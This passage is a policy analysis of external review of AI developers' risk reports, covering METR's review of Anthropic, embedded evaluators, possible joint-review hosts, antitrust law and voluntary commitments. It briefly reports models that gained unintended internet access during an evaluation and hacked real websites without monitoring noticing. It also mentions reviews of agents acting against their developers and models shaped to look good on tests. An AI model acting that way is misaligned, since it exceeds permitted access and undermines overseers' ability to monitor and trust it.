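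The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 employees had immediately answered "unlikely", Anthropic could not have concluded that the chance was very low.

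Five survey participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. Staff also knew from the survey's title and opening line that the company would use their answers to help rule a higher risk level in or out.

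Even a better survey would leave a gap in Anthropic's argument. An AI system could run all the experiments, write all the code and analyse all the results while people still chose the research direction. This wouldn't be full automation, but it could still greatly speed up AI development. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields did.

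METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested the model itself and because, months after the model's release, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous science. Some of Anthropic's private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, also supported this view. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the problems as critical.

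### The corrections

METR published two versions of this review on 8 May 2026. The original covers the report as it stood on 27 April. METR wrote the updated version assuming that Anthropic would make certain changes.

One change was to correct the summary of the survey result. Anthropic had told METR privately that one of the five employees never directly answered the question about the threshold, so an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. The other change was to describe the software improvements as "modest", as the survey had but the report had not. Assuming Anthropic would make both changes, METR dropped one significant criticism and one minor one.

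METR could find both errors only because it had the survey questions and Anthropic's private answers. A member of the public could have objected to a sample of 16 but could not have known that a reply was miscounted. This is probably the best evidence so far that access to non-public information improves a review.

The corrections were small, though, and would make the report describe the survey accurately without making the survey itself stronger. METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%. It also suggested tracking Anthropic's spending on resources for AI research, a figure that would belong in a capability plan. In the updated version, METR still concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and advised readers to consult the original.

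METR's work took two months, from 6 March to 8 May. Its findings applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but by the time METR finished, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. An annual review would be out of date in the same way unless it also covered models still in development.

Anthropic must get an external review once it decides that a model can dramatically speed up AI research. This is the same kind of judgement that METR criticised. If Anthropic relies on a weak survey and wrongly decides that a model can't do this, it won't have to show its reasoning to an outsider.

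### One reviewer at four companies

METR also tried a review not tied to any company's own report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models and could read the reasoning they wrote out before answering. It prepared a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR published.

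METR's pilot came closer to a common review than anything Anthropic had arranged alone. METR chose the question and put it to all four developers over the same month, so none of them could steer the review towards its strongest subject. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it named. That is more reassuring than the companies' own word, though readers still have to trust METR. The pilot dealt with present risks and didn't examine the companies' spending or plans.

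### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering February to July. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic's risk report seems to have had no external review. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that the Trust had the power to request one but had not used it, and thought it should do so next time. He praised Anthropic for disclosing a lot of information it could have withheld, some of it alarming.

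The report did contain a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The review included a concern, shared by Mowshowitz, that Anthropic might shape its models to look good on the tests it uses to judge them. That criticism may be sensible, but Claude is not an independent reviewer.

The most serious disclosure was that the filters that stop people using Claude to build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback on its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

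The gap was therefore open when Anthropic published its February report, which listed the filters among its safeguards. METR did not review the chapters on chemical and biological weapons. Even if it had, it might have missed the gap, because Anthropic had not noticed it and so could not have disclosed it in the report. A reviewer would have had a much better chance of finding it by listing every route to the model and checking whether the filters were running on each one.

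Mowshowitz gave another example. Anthropic relied partly on its monitoring to argue that it would notice seriously misaligned behaviour. But he pointed out that the company had not noticed that its models had unintended internet access during an evaluation and hacked real websites. It found out only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

### Evaluators inside the companies

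Evaluators should find such checks easier if they work inside the company. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to bring in outside evaluators, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and watch how the company makes decisions. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

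On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR staff had company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and they generally can't see the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Other METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work.

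Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) described Anthropic's three levels of evaluator. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. In October only METR had reached the top level, which adds employee-level access.

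OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators each cover a particular question. By early December, METR's team had been at Anthropic for less than two months, too short to judge whether evaluators find more with permanent access than during a visit.

### Money, access and the right to publish

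METR states in its *Featured Research* that it does not accept payment for its risk assessments. However, developers have given it access to models and free use of them, and it could not do much of its work without that access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's admission that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it worked from a research centre that hosted some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

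Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with close personal ties to its own staff, but not those with such ties to employees of other developers. It also advises against teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR does not depend on the companies for fees, but its reputation depends heavily on what they let it see. Stricter rules might leave hardly anyone qualified to review. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise would probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

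Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because another part of the firm works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. A harsh assessment could damage that work. NPR noted that neither company had mentioned the conflict in its announcement.

A developer can also weaken a review by allowing too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio published these details under the same standard, so readers can judge how much weight to give its findings.

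Evaluators have gained more control over publication since the spring. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire May review, but it didn't veto or redact anything. METR accepted the veto because the process was a pilot, and wanted later agreements to allow only redactions. METR's embedded team now has such an agreement. Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR can state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

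SecureBio has no such protection when it reviews Anthropic. If an organisation at the lowest level published nothing, an outsider could not tell whether it had found nothing worth reporting or Anthropic had refused permission. A company could remove the doubt by publicly listing each review when it begins and adding the date when it ends. Anthropic did let METR tell people about the spring review while it was under way.

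### After an unfavourable finding

No external reviewer can stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust must also approve it, but only if Anthropic's case relies largely on comparing its risks with those of other developers. A reviewer can publish a criticism and hope that employees, customers or officials act on it.

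Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. METR's staff have a similar inside view of the company, but unlike bank examiners, they don't work for an authority that can order changes.

The policy does not require Anthropic to respond to its reviewers either. The next Risk Report must cover changes in safeguards and missed roadmap goals, but it doesn't have to address the previous reviewer's recommendations. Anthropic could fix this with little effort by stating which recommendations it accepted, when it would finish the work, and why it rejected the others. If it rejected METR's advice to survey more people, for example, readers could see the reason.

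Some of the evidence did change between the two reports. Mowshowitz described a test in the August report of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on it, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Readers learn more from figures like these than from a box marked "unlikely", but it doesn't follow that METR's criticism led Anthropic to publish them.

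### Why developers keep evidence from the public

Anthropic keeps some of its safety evidence private for much the same reasons it redacts its roadmap. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access so they can publish their conclusions without releasing everything they saw.

METR's report of 5 November 2026 tested that arrangement. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had interviewed researchers and seen benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic redacted a great deal. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR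 was worried about.

McCandlish's argument is convincing for technical methods. If METR had described a new training technique, rivals could have copied it within months. The argument is weaker for overall results, such as the rate of progress, which METR did publish. Commercial secrecy and public safety are also both reasons to make the same redactions here, so an outsider can't easily tell which one led to a particular cut.

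A reviewer with access similar to an employee's could handle the most sensitive part of an annual plan the same way, by reporting that a safeguard would come too late for a model but not publishing the planned date of either.

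## Who could run a joint review, and what competition law allows

A joint review needs a host that can read several rivals' unpublished plans, judge them competently and keep them confidential. It must also comply with competition law, which can forbid rivals from exchanging information even when their aim is safety. An industry association, an international organisation, a government institute or a new standards body could host the review, and each would be good at a different part of the work.

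### Four possible hosts

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, already brings together most of the leading American developers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which makes the Grok models, was not on the list. The Forum has a fund for independent safety research, and its members voluntarily share some information with one another. Felstead found very few public details about how this sharing works, so outsiders can't tell whether members discuss anything as sensitive as their safety and capability plans. The Forum would also find it awkward to publish harsh findings about its own members.

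The OECD could claim to be more neutral, but its questionnaire leaves out confidential material, and it would have to hire engineers who could judge whether security claims were true. It also has little leverage, because a developer would lose hardly anything if the OECD removed its report.

Government testing institutes have more relevant experience. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 piece in the newsletter aicentral, the US Commerce Department's institute had completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many of them before release. Competition law is also less of an obstacle, because companies would give their plans to officials rather than to rivals. However, the government of the day would decide what to publish, and a Chinese or French developer might not want to send its plans to the US government.

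The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is the only one of the four whose founders aim to write safety standards for the most capable models. It is also the hardest to assess, because much about it is undecided or unreported.

| Possible host | Who takes part | Expert staff | Access to unpublished plans | Power to publish | Power to expel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers in 2025 | Could borrow from members | Whatever members choose to share | Depends on members | Unclear |
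| OECD | Any organisation that files a report | Mainly policy analysts | None at present | Publishes companies' answers in full | Little effect on a developer |
| Government testing institute | Developers that agree to testing | Government testers | By agreement, unless a law requires it | Up to the government | None, though a law could add penalties |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | None announced | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

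Expulsion would worry a developer only if membership were worth having. If insurers or government buyers required membership, a host could threaten to expel a company that refused to fix a serious fault. But if competitors controlled expulsion, they could use it to push out a smaller company.

### The planned standards authority

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body like the one Hassabis had proposed (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's name is still tentative, and the working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive.

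Stan wrote that the authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. It could also turn vague commitments, such as a promise to "protect" model weights, into standards that an auditor can test.

None of these functions includes an annual review of plans, but certified auditors and common standards would make one much easier to add. The White House accord requires its signatories to find an outside auditor or evaluator, so the authority's certificates might be in demand from the start.

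The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but Stan wrote that the federal version stalled after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Nobody has explained what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules, or whether a developer such as Cohere could join on equal terms and vote. Cohere's Aidan Gomez has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel".

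Funding is another difficulty. Hassabis wrote that the funding for such a body would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power for its tests. If three founders provided most of the money, they could weaken the authority by giving it less. A levy fixed for several years would reduce that danger.

The authority's target date had not yet passed in early December, and the companies do not appear to have announced a launch.

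### The White House accord and broken promises

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to review compliance. It has no penalties, and its deadlines came only in December. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

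The accord does not create a host for a joint review, since it assigns each company's compliance to a committee of that company's own board. However, Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reported that a Department of Justice (DOJ) memo of 3 December cited the accord on the need for rigorous internal controls that detect and fix problems quickly. A signatory under criminal investigation might have to explain why its controls fell short. The department also stressed that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI, so it is unlikely to check on companies routinely.

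The FTC could go further if a company misled the public. The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and the commission generally asks whether a statement would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. For example, a developer might tell subscribers that outside experts test every model before release, then release one without outside testing. The commission wouldn't need an AI safety law to act, because the offence would be the false statement.

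The FTC's treatment of Facebook shows how slowly enforcement can work. In 2012 the company settled FTC charges that it had broken privacy promises to its users, and it paid no fine. In 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that settlement, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so a developer's first broken promise may cost it fairly little.

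Plans are harder to police than claims about the present. A company that sincerely meant to finish a safeguard by June, and failed, has not necessarily deceived anyone. Anthropic calls its roadmap goals "not hard commitments", which would give it a ready defence. To act against OpenAI over its 20% promise, the FTC would have had to show that the promise mattered to people who used or paid for OpenAI's products, and most of them had probably never heard of the Superalignment team.

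The commission also can't punish a developer for a promise it never made. If it pursued only companies with precise goals, others would learn to publish vague goals. It would do better to concentrate on false reports of completed work, which are easier to prove and would damage a review more than a missed deadline would.

### Why an exchange of plans is suspect

Suppose a developer could release a stronger model in June but learns from a joint review that its main rival won't be ready until October. It can now wait until September without losing customers. The two companies haven't agreed to anything, but customers get the better model three months later.

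Disclosure is supposed to reassure companies that they don't have to race, but competition law exists partly to stop rivals from giving one another such reassurance. If disclosure led a developer to delay releasing a model, a competition lawyer would call the delay a harm, but someone worried about AI safety might call it a success if the developer used the time to test the model. This conflict is most serious for capability plans, and careful drafting can't fully remove it.

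Felstead explained that exchanging future prices, product strategies and similar information can help rivals coordinate even without a formal agreement. Projected release dates are one example. Reviewers can also learn such information without being told. An engineer who tests a competitor's unreleased model may be able to guess when it will be ready.

According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, companies can share incident reports and information about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques much as they already share warnings about cyberattacks, while discussions of capabilities, release timing, training investment, deployment conditions and the pace of innovation are legally riskier.

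Most of a safety plan therefore seems reasonably safe to share, but most of a capability plan does not. Safety spending is harder to classify because the figures can reveal how fast a company is growing.

### What American law forbids

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides on its own to delay a model does not break it.

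If there is an agreement, a court has to decide how closely to examine it. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Which approach the court takes often decides the outcome. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warned that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classes as a naked restriction of output.

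The law firm contrasted two ways companies could describe their cooperation. "We will collectively slow capability development" sounds like a restriction of output. A promise to invest jointly in safety research, while each company sets its own timetable, sounds like an ordinary research project. The example shows that the legal problem comes from agreeing to slow development, so different wording alone wouldn't protect companies that had secretly agreed to do so.

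Felstead applied the law to four kinds of pause that Alaga and Schuett had described in 2023:

- A developer pauses on its own, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern, because it has agreed nothing with its rivals.
- Developers sign a contract to pause if one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The risk is considerable, since a court could see a plain restriction of output.
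- Each developer makes a separate agreement with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. This may still restrict output, though independent tests and strict criteria would give the companies a better argument for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Developers that obey it do not violate competition law.

The shared-auditor case matters most for a joint review. The companies never negotiate with one another, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. An independent host therefore doesn't solve the competition-law problem if its members have promised to act together on its signals.

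The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint safety work some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason when companies sign a contract for joint research or testing, or when an organisation develops standards. Companies and organisations that notify the DOJ and the FTC can also limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the usual triple. The Act would probably cover a shared test for whether models help people make biological weapons. It excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets or distributes its products, so Felstead doubted that it would cover a pause.

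The companies have little official guidance on anything in between. In December 2024 the DOJ and FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. One of the "safety zones" in those guidelines covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, but the leading AI developers would probably have been too large to use it. The agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral.

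### Whether developers need a waiver

When Amodei asked for a narrow waiver in September, Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Both may be right, since Amodei was asking for permission to coordinate the pace of development and OpenAI was defending talks about safety.

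Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a waiver but have been fairly unconcerned about safety talks. Stanley Woodward, head of the DOJ's antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI. He offered to meet any leading developer that had a concern and said none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, Law360 was reporting that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

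Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption. Mondaq quoted him as saying that the law does not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Someone must still decide which collaborations are legitimate, so some projects could be unlawful.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts in November about an antitrust exemption. Most opposed one, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards and defended them as safety measures. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety within existing law, which is encouraging for the planned authority.

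One contributor objected even to weighing safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision against a society of engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument, although the possible accident is much larger.

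A letter from the DOJ would give more certainty than speeches. Under its business review procedure, companies describe a project in advance and the department says how it might respond. Felstead recommended this as one option, but pointed out that private plaintiffs could still sue and that a new administration could take a different position.

The first private suit came on 18 September, when four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of other paying customers. They claimed that the companies had formed an illegal pact largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three publicly agreed with it. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs objected to "collective restraint" but not to each company slowing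 down by itself.

The claim looks difficult to prove if it rests mainly on public statements, because companies' agreement with an essay is weak evidence that they agreed on a date. Minutes of a joint review in which companies discussed their next training runs would give such plaintiffs much better evidence. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to attend, even if they expected to win in court.

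### European law

European competition law covers some conduct that involves no formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) noted, in a discussion of pricing software, that the European Commission can act against "concerted practices or information exchange". Rival developers that shared release plans and then adjusted their own could be at risk even if they had made no promises to each other.

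European rules also recognise that joint research can benefit consumers, particularly when companies bring different skills to it. But research partners can break those rules by agreeing how much of the result to use. European carmakers were allowed to work together on technology to reduce emissions, but they then agreed not to do better than the law required. The Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

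AI developers could make the same mistake in a safety scheme. If a joint standard requires 20 days of outside testing, a company must remain free to allow 40 and to advertise that it does. An understanding not to exceed 20 days would be illegal and would make models less safe.

Europe's top competition official doesn't seem eager to relax the rules. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that she had raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. A scheme with members in both places would have to satisfy the stricter authority on each point.

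### A design that lowers the legal risk

A joint review could avoid most of these problems by not letting rivals see one another's capability plans. Each developer would send its safety and capability plans separately to an independent secretariat, whose staff would work for none of the companies. The staff would compare each developer's two plans to find safeguards that would arrive too late.

If a model were due in March and its security upgrade only in June, the secretariat would point out the gap to that developer alone. The company would decide by itself whether to speed up the upgrade, delay the model or keep to its plan, and the secretariat would not tell the other members what it decided. A year later, when the dates no longer helped competitors, the secretariat would publish the finding with the company's name and say whether the gap had closed.

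Members need no such secrecy about safety methods. If one company invents a better test for deception, it can give the others the code and results and tell them what mistakes it made. Engineers on loan from rivals could review this work in full, as long as they never saw the capability plans. The secretariat should also offer these methods to developers outside the scheme, leaving out details that would help an attacker, because keeping them among members would strengthen the complaint about a cartel.

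Members could also receive combined figures for capabilities, but with so few frontier developers, it is hard to hide each company's figure in a total. Suppose three companies plan to use 100, 150 and 350 units of computing power next year, and the secretariat publishes only the total of 600. The smallest company can subtract its own 100 and learn that the other two plan to use 500 between them. If it can estimate from one rival's data centres that the rival will use about 150, it can work out that the other will use about 350. The secretariat would have to publish broad ranges, wait until the year was over, or do both.

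The rules should state that no member agrees to delay, limit or coordinate a release, and a competition lawyer should attend every meeting between members. The organisers could then ask the DOJ for a business review letter and register the joint testing under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Neither step would prevent a private lawsuit, but both should make one harder to win.

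A government institute could do the secretariat's work on capability plans, while the planned authority handled safety methods and auditor certification. This would give each the work it does best and keep the most sensitive figures out of a body funded by three competitors. If the government lost interest, an independent nonprofit could take over, though it would need funding.

### What the design gives up

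Under this design, the best-qualified reviewers couldn't compare a company's safeguards with the models it plans to release, which is the most important comparison. An engineer at a rival company who has trained a similar model may see at once that a safeguard designed for today's systems won't work on the one due in March, but that engineer can examine only the safeguard and doesn't know about the March model. The secretariat sees both, so it would have to hire people with the same expertise, and AI companies pay such people extremely well.

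The companies would also get much less reassurance. A range of figures from last year won't calm a developer that fears a rival's secret training run. The developer might learn that its rivals' safety methods are good and still believe those rivals are about to overtake it. The design can help companies do better safety work but does little to slow a race.

Companies that want to slow down together would still need a law, or a waiver of the kind Amodei requested. A reviewer can tell each company separately that its safeguards are late, and all of them might then choose to wait, but none could be sure that the others had.

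## Whether AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

A developer that can't see whether its rivals are waiting has to judge them by how well they kept earlier promises. Since 2023, companies have mostly done what took little effort or was easy to announce. They have published little about some of the promises that outsiders most need to check. Four leading developers have also weakened the most demanding promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe.

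### Eight promises to the White House

The most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 signatories on their commitments to President Biden's White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to have people try to make their models misbehave, share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report faults. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

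The researchers turned these eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and whether it limits access to people who need it. The researchers used only what each company had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and news reports, so a company could raise its score by publishing more. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

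OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The reported average varies slightly, from 52% in the abstract on the proceedings' website to 53.3% in the published conference paper's results and 54% in its abstract. The 16 individual scores average 52.5%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. (The paper gives 22.9% elsewhere, but the individual company scores average 17%.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme against insider threats.

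A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score the same as a company that did not protect them. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good security reasons to keep their defences private. The study therefore measures disclosure as well as performance, and nobody can tell from the 17% how well the companies protect their weights, though it does show that outsiders had almost no way to check. Wang and colleagues pointed out that at least one company met every indicator on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

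Some scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated content, but half of them got full marks without doing anything because they made no audio or image models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. They had little choice, because the White House had not explained what "protecting children" required.

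The companies' own accounts were even more generous. Meta claimed that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. Salesforce cited a program that pays outsiders to find security faults, but did not say that the program covered its AI systems. In a peer review, a reviewer from another company could have asked about both claims before publication.

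Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged about 74%, against about 40% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies meet their commitments, so it may have contributed to its members' higher scores. But its members are also among the largest developers and have plenty of staff to write documents. One of the 30 indicators was whether a company belonged to a body that shared information about risks, and companies met it largely by being in the Forum. That indicator accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

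The study also can't show that the White House commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to explain what they had done differently because of it.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

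The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Ten of them have published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. None of them was among the 12 developers with published frameworks in December 2025.

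Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, which suggests that they finished because of the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and did not publish a full version until August.

The companies that never published a safety framework faced very few consequences. When the Future of Life Institute graded frameworks in July 2026, Mistral and Z.ai still had none. Its reviewers gave Mistral an F and Z.ai a D-, partly because Z.ai had signed relevant commitments. Some of the six might argue that they don't train frontier models, but that would have been a better reason for not signing than it is for signing and then publishing nothing.

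Under the Seoul text, each company was also to set thresholds for intolerable risk and commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. A company that published a framework on time had done only the easier part. Whether it would do the much harder part depended on how it worded its own rules on stopping.

### Grades from C+ to F

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, and asked seven outside experts to grade it. It also sent each company a 35-question survey.

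| Developer | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

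Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. Some of these changes are tiny, and OpenAI missed a C+, worth 2.3 on the institute's scale, by only 0.02. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel. A company's grade could therefore have fallen in July even if its conduct had not got worse.

Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every reviewer graded every area. The institute publishes only their average, so readers can't tell whether seven people agreed that Google deserved a C or some gave it a B and others a D. Like the White House study, the index relies mainly on what companies choose to publish. The institute left out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

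The reviewers found cases where a company's conduct contradicted its policy. Meta, for example, had a reasonable whistleblower policy but had also enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company, so a reviewer who read only the policy would have rated Meta too highly.

In early December, the Future of Life Institute's website still listed the Summer edition as its most recent.

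Stanford researchers' narrower Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they publish about the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The researchers had changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. But the rise in openness across the first two editions did not continue.

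### Weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when a model approached a dangerous level.

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to make a strong argument that its models are safe, and tied that promise to how its competitors are doing. Mowshowitz worked through the possibilities:

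- If Anthropic is well ahead, it promises to make the strong argument.
- If its competitors have strong safeguards, it promises at least to match them.
- If a competitor does better than Anthropic's own standard, it will try to keep up but promises nothing.
- If a close competitor has worse safeguards, the policy contains no clear promise. He thought this was the most likely situation and expected Anthropic to carry on.

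Anthropic's reason was that one developer pausing while others continued without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe". This is a serious argument when rivals are only weeks behind. It is less convincing if a pause by a leading developer would persuade governments that the danger was real, which Anthropic can't rule out without pausing.

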